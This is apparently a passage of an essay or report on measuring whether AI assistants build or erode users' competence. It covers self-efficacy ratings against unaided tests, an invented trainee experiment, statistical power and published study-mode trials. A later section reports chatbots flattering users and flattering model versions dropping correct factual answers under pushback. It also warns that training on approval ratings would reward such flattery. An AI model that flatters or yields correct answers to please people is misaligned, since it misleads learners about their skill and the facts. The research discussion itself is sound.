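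| 40 → 80 | 40 → 30 | 0 → +50 | The person has lost skill and feels more capable |
| 80 → 60 | 50 → 60 | +30 → 0 | The person has improved and become more realistic |
| 60 → 40 | 60 → 60 | 0 → −20 | The person has lost confidence but no skill |
| 60 → 40 | 60 → 40 | 0 → 0 | The person has lost skill and knows it |

A rise in self-efficacy is good when skill has risen with it, or when the person used to underrate themselves. Maier's participants all tended to underrate themselves, so an assistant that made them more confident without improving their skill with fractions would still have made them better calibrated.

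A rise in self-efficacy is a warning sign when confidence is higher than the test score justifies, particularly if the person will have to work alone or decide which tasks to keep rather than hand to the AI. So is a rise accompanied by a fall in AUC, even if average confidence looks right, because the person has become worse at judging where they need help. If only with-AI self-efficacy has risen, the evaluator should compare it with assisted performance rather than the unassisted test score.

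A fall in self-efficacy may be a healthy correction, as in the fourth row, or it may reflect a higher standard, which a retrospective rating can help detect. The fifth row is troubling because people who wrongly doubt themselves may stop practising and eventually move to the sixth. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who were less confident of doing the task without AI asked for full answers more often. They also did worse on the test, so some of them were probably right to doubt themselves.

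## Putting the measures together in one evaluation

A single experiment can combine the confidence ratings, the tests and a comparison group. Suppose a retail chain is considering two AI assistants for its trainee analysts, who rank products by profit, as Nadia does. One supplies a finished ranking on request. The other gives hints and comments on the trainee's own attempt, but never a complete ranking. Both run on the same language model and can open the same workbooks, so neither has an advantage in accuracy.

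### The steps

The chain randomly assigns its trainees to three groups. One works without AI, one gets the answer-giving assistant, and one gets the hint-giving assistant.

| When | What trainees do | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Rate their unaided and checking self-efficacy, then take an unaided test and a checking test | None |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Produce the same set of rankings, which the evaluator marks for task success | As assigned |
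| End of week 4 | Repeat the ratings and both tests with new workbooks | None |
| Weeks 5 to 8 | Do other work that involves no rankings | None |
| End of week 8 | Repeat the ratings and both tests, with some unfamiliar problems added | None |

Trainees rate themselves before each test, because an hour of struggling with workbooks would change the ratings. The checking test mixes sound rankings with rankings that contain planted errors. Nobody uses an assistant between weeks four and eight, because the last test would otherwise measure the combined effects of two periods of AI use.

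The evaluation needs three versions of each test, and they will never be equally hard. If the last version were the hardest, trainees in every arm would seem to have forgotten something. The chain can avoid this by giving the versions in a different order to different trainees within each arm. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes another solution, used in a school trial in Sierra Leone. The company that scored the tests used item response theory, a statistical method that puts different tests on one scale by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together. It also scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used AI.

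The analysis includes all trainees in the arm they were assigned to, even if they never opened their assistant. In the fraction experiments, people who turned down help tended to be stronger. If that is also true here, leaving out the non-users would bias the comparison.

The chain should also decide in advance which result will determine which assistant it chooses, because with several measures and two testing dates, at least one result will probably favour whichever assistant the managers already like. The unaided test at the end of week 4 is a sensible result to use, and the retest can show whether any difference lasts.

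### Confidence and skill rank the assistants differently

These are invented average results. The checking test uses d′, the measure of how well people tell faulty work from sound work.

| | No AI | Answer-giving AI | Hint-giving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success in weeks 1 to 4 | 60 | 92 | 85 |
| Unaided test | 50 → 62 | 50 → 52 | 50 → 66 |
| Unaided self-efficacy | 50 → 60 | 50 → 66 | 50 → 58 |
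| Checking test (d′) | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| Checking self-efficacy | 40 → 44 | 40 → 58 | 40 → 46 |
| Unaided retest in week 8 | 59 | 51 | 64 |

Relative to the no-AI arm, the assistants had these effects:

| | Answer-giving AI | Hint-giving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided test | (52 − 50) − (62 − 50) = −10 | (66 − 50) − (62 − 50) = +4 |
| Unaided self-efficacy | (66 − 50) − (60 − 50) = +6 | (58 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −2 |

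The answer-giving assistant is better by eight points on self-efficacy but worse by 14 on the test. It also does better on task success, so a company that collected only success rates and confidence ratings would choose it, even though it taught trainees the least.

Trainees with the answer-giving assistant also became much more confident that they could find its mistakes, but slightly worse at finding them. By week 8, trainees in all three arms had forgotten a little, but the gaps in unaided scores were still −8 and +5, so the loss wasn't just a brief reaction to losing the tool.

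The −2 for the hint-giving assistant is not worrying. The trainees who used it gained confidence, only slightly less than those who worked alone, and at the end they rated themselves eight points below their test score. Comments on their mistakes may have raised their standards, and a retrospective rating could help show whether this happened.

Published studies often lack one of these measures. For example, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, a 2026 paper on learning mathematical proofs, reports that students with earlier access to an AI tutor did better on homework but no differently on midterm exams. The researchers measured self-efficacy only once, so they couldn't tell whether the tutor had changed it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* described an experiment with more than 1,000 students, in which ChatGPT improved their work on a university assignment.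 That result doesn't show what the students could do afterwards without ChatGPT.

### How many people the evaluation needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the difference between two arms in standard deviations. An effect half as large therefore needs four times as many people.

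| Effect (d) | People per arm | If the chain assigns whole teams | Allowing for 15% dropout as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 190 | 225 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 770 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,060 | 3,600 |

If trainees' test scores have a standard deviation of 20, the ten-point loss is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, and 63 people per arm would be enough to detect it. The four-point gain is an effect of only 0.2 standard deviations.

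The third column applies if the chain gives each team one arm, perhaps to stop trainees from borrowing a colleague's assistant. People in a team share a manager and similar work, so their scores tend to be alike and each additional person provides less new information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of a team and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. The table assumes teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, which gives a factor of 1.95. Adding teams helps more than enlarging them. With this ρ, even a huge team would provide no more information than 20 unrelated people.

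The trial in Sierra Leone shows how much clustering can reduce precision. It assigned 48 whole classrooms, and 1,423 pupils took the mathematics tests both before and after. The standard error of the main result was 0.115 standard deviations, about what one would expect from assigning 300 pupils individually.

To allow for dropout, the evaluator divides the required sample by the share of people expected to stay. But a larger sample doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each arm. If struggling trainees quit when they have no AI but stay when an assistant helps them, the no-AI average will rise and the assistants will look worse than they are. In Sierra Leone, 93.3% of the pupils with AI took the final test, compared with 90.7% of the others. Even if the extra pupils who stayed were one standard deviation weaker than the rest, the result would have changed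 by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

A baseline test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test roughly halves the number of people needed, if the chain assigns people individually. It also corrects for chance differences between the groups at the start. In Sierra Leone, the pupils who used AI started about 0.17 standard deviations behind. They finished 0.22 ahead, which wasn't significant, but Google and Fab AI estimated a significant effect of 0.26 after adjusting for the baseline.

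Small studies often can't settle whether AI assistance builds or reduces competence. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used a chatbot in a guided way scored 14 points higher on the final exam than those who used none, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3 to +31. The researchers also grouped students by how they used AI, so better students may have chosen the guided approach.

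A semester-long experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared two sections of an economics course, one of which could use AI. Gizmodo's *This Professor Let Half His Class Use AI. Here's What Happened* reports that AI use increased students' confidence and engagement but not their exam results. The experiment had only 57 students, according to *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, which gives it 80% power only for effects of about 0.74 standard deviations or more. Each condition also had only one section, so any other difference between the sections could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

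A chain with only 150 trainees could assign them individually, 50 to each arm. It would then have about a 70% chance of detecting the ten-point loss, a 17% chance of detecting the four-point gain, and a 94% chance of detecting the 14-point difference between the two assistants. If the chain has already decided to provide an assistant and only needs to choose which, it could drop the no-AI arm and put 75 people in each of the others. It would then learn which assistant was better for unaided skill, but not whether either was better than having no assistant.

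### Why usage logs can't replace the tests

Chatbot companies already have records of millions of conversations, but these are not enough to measure learning because they cover only what people ask for and receive, not what they could do alone before or afterwards.

A logged request to explain a formula could come from a beginner who is learning it or an expert who is checking it. If Nadia sends fewer requests each week, she may need less help, or she may have switched to another chatbot. Fan combined public data on AI use with education requirements for 670 American occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12% to 13% in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or more, and below 1% in those that require little preparation. Use was therefore concentrated in skilled occupations, but these data don't show whether any particular user was applying an old skill or learning a new one.

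Conversation logs can look excellent even when pupils learn little. In Sierra Leone, an automated classifier classed 91% of the pupils' conversations, weighted by length, as aimed at building understanding or skill, and only 2% of the AI's messages as giving direct solutions. Yet the estimated effect on test scores was about +0.35 standard deviations in grade 8 and −0.08 in grade 7. The conversations may have been worse in grade 7. The researchers couldn't match conversations to individual scores because pupils worked in pairs on shared devices.

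### Fan's proposal to link logs to tests

Fan proposes recruiting students who already use a general-purpose chatbot for coursework and who agree to let researchers link their conversations to their test results. A classifier would label every exchange by topic and by who did each part of the work, such as planning, writing, checking or correcting. Students would also take baseline, immediate, delayed and transfer tests on the same topics, all without AI. Researchers could then see whether students who delegated more learned less.

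Because students choose how much to delegate, Fan also proposes an experiment that randomly assigns people to assistants that give answers, hints, feedback on an attempt, or an evaluation of it. Fan expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in ordinary coursework, smaller than in most trials, and so plans for thousands of students.

Fan reports two failed pilot analyses of public data. In one, Fan tried to classify 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using only the first verb in each. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed well with each other (κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less with the verb method (κ = 0.49). A classifier of conversations could go wrong in the same way, so researchers need to compare it with human judgements before using it.

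The other pilot used the chatbot conversations and grades of 181 university students. Their scores were much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the pilot couldn't show that AI caused the gap. The sample was also too small to compare different styles of use. Even two equal groups of about 90 would have 80% power only to detect effects of at least 0.42 standard deviations.

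Linking private conversations to test scores could easily become surveillance. Fan requires that students can refuse without academic penalty, and that researchers, not teachers or disciplinary staff, control the data and delete it after a fixed time. Nobody may use the labels for important decisions about an individual. Researchers must also check whether the classifier makes more mistakes about multilingual students and students with disabilities. Fan wants students and teachers to help design the study, but acknowledges that they had no part in the proposal.

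These conditions seem right, but consent is voluntary, and students who delegate most of their coursework have the most reason to refuse. The study could therefore miss the students it most needs to include. The proposal also leaves out self-efficacy. A few self-efficacy ratings before each test would take a minute or two and would show whether students who learned less had noticed.

### What companies have published about their study modes

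Several chatbots have a study mode, which guides users through a problem instead of answering it straight away. OpenAI and Google had both published some results by June 2026, although Fan found no published evaluation of learning outcomes for any study mode up to mid-2026.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used different versions of ChatGPT's study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. Students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems reduced some students' study time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI was still analysing the data when it announced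 these results.

Google's trial in Sierra Leone is stronger evidence. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and a separate company wrote and ran the tests. Teachers used Guided Learning, the study mode of Google's chatbot Gemini, in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) presents this as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The estimate is less precise than that range suggests, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, or about six weeks to three years on the same conversion.

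Neither study included a group that used the company's ordinary chatbot, so neither shows that a study mode teaches more than a chatbot that just gives answers. The Sierra Leonean accounts were also locked to Guided Learning, whereas students elsewhere can easily switch back to direct answers, as Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* points out. Pupils who began with stronger mathematics gained more, so the average gain is a poor guide to how much struggling pupils gained.

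Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) have registered a trial of Guided Learning in Indian science classes. OpenAI is testing a set of learning measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students, using automated grading of conversations along with standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking. In *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a commentator at Durham University is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure after mixed results on the old one. The suspicion is reasonable, although OpenAI is right that one exam can't show how learning develops over months. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing unaided test scores alongside the new measures.

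Good results for one product don't carry over to another. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students participated much less in online course activities. Across all courses the estimate was −0.29, which did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts this trial with another study, which found hints that AI-powered mathematics practice benefits struggling middle-school pupils.

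Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of cause and effect in its November review, up from 20 in March, but still describes the evidence as sparse.

### If self-efficacy becomes a training target

Self-efficacy ratings take minutes to collect, while the trainees' unaided test came after a month of work, so a developer who wanted a chatbot to build competence might train it on the ratings. That training would reinforce anything that raises the ratings, which can include finished answers, easy tasks and praise as well as good teaching. A developer who compared the two invented assistants on unaided self-efficacy would keep the one that gives answers, and might make the same mistake with every later version.

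OpenAI plans to use learning outcomes to improve its models, and its measures include short questionnaires for learners, so the weight it gives their answers will matter. It hasn't announced that it will train models on self-efficacy.

*First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* (2025) reports an example of flattery in a learning tool. The reviewer interrupted a literature lesson to ask what the point was, and the chatbot praised this as the sort of deep question strong students ask. This is one anecdote about an early version, but such praise could easily raise a student's confidence without teaching anything.

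In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested more systematically how people respond to flattery. They used instructions to create three versions of one model, an objective one and two flattering ones, and compared them with the model's default behaviour. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. In another, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after getting feedback from the AI.

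| Version | Factual answers still correct after a user pushed back | Discussions after which people were less confident in their opinion | Average improvement in the emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 60% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The first column comes from automated tests and the others from the two studies. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower than the default for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. So a developer who trained on approval would have a reason to move away from the most reliable version, with no detectable benefit to people's writing.

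The effect on self-efficacy is less clear because the researchers didn't measure it. They measured people's confidence in an opinion about plastic bags, rather than in their ability to do a task, and nobody wrote an email without AI feedback afterwards. The average change in confidence didn't differ significantly between versions, and the flattering versions got no better ratings than the default. Flattery may have a limited effect on people already used to agreeable chatbots. The objective version may also have seemed cold, since the instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree.

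Bandura held that failure quickly undoes confidence that rests on praise. If so, ratings collected after an unaided task should be harder to inflate than ratings collected at the end of a chat. If a developer rewarded accurate self-ratings instead of high ones, a model could meet that target by discouraging overconfident people without teaching them anything. It seems better to train on unaided test results, where they are available, and keep self-efficacy ratings out of the reward. Developers could then still use the ratings to detect when confidence rises but skill doesn't.

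Encouragement is appropriate when it is accurate. The trainees with the hint-giving assistant underrated themselves by eight points, so telling one of them "you ranked the last six workbooks correctly without a hint" would be kind and accurate.

### Which skills are worth keeping

A loss of unaided competence matters only if the skill is worth having. Few people can now work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Practice also takes time that people could spend on something else. And the answer-giving assistant did produce the best rankings.

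Suppose the chain cares only about correct rankings, and that the trainees' scores in the experiment predict their later work. When the assistant is available, trainees with the answer-giving version do better by 92 − 85 = 7 points. When it isn't, they do worse by 66 − 52 = 14 points. If p is the share of work they must do without AI, the two assistants are equally good when

7(1 − p) = 14p, so p = 1/3.

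The answer-giving assistant is therefore better for a trainee who works alone on less than a third of rankings. If a mistake made without AI does five times as much harm as one made with it, perhaps because AI fails when mistakes matter most, the threshold falls to one in eleven. An employer with a reliable assistant could sensibly accept that its trainees lack this skill.

The calculation leaves out several things. People who can't rank products may also be unable to check a ranking, as the invented checking scores suggest. Other skills may depend on this one, as algebra depends on arithmetic. Losing a skill is also much less serious if people can relearn it in a day than if relearning takes years. And some people want to write or calculate well for its own sake.

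The OECD (2026) recommends that schools mainly teach skills such as independent thinking and the foundations of each subject, first without generative AI, then with educational versions, and finally with general-purpose ones. This cautious order makes sense for children because nobody knows which skills they will need, but it is less persuasive for a 50-year-old accountant who has to use a new tax form once.

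The people who would be harmed by a loss of skill should have most of the say in how much skill to preserve. An employer gets the seven extra points of task success, but a trainee who changes jobs still has the 14-point deficit. If employers decide alone, they will probably preserve too little skill. In medicine, patients bear much of the risk, so there is a case for professional rules about regular unaided practice, like those for airline pilots. Pupils can't judge what they will need later, so teachers, parents and public authorities have to decide for them.

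Companies that sell assistants are badly placed to make this choice, since they may profit when people can't do without the product. OpenAI accepts that education systems and teachers should guide the trade-offs. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of its November report on AI in education, the company also says that usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. Estonia has taken a step in this direction through AI Leap, its national programme for AI in schools, which has published an independent risk assessment by the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu, although the university is also helping OpenAI develop its learning measures.

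Adults can make many of these choices themselves if they know the results. A trainee who learns that the group given answers scored 52 without AI and the group given hints scored 66 might use hints for most of the month and ask for finished rankings when a deadline is close.
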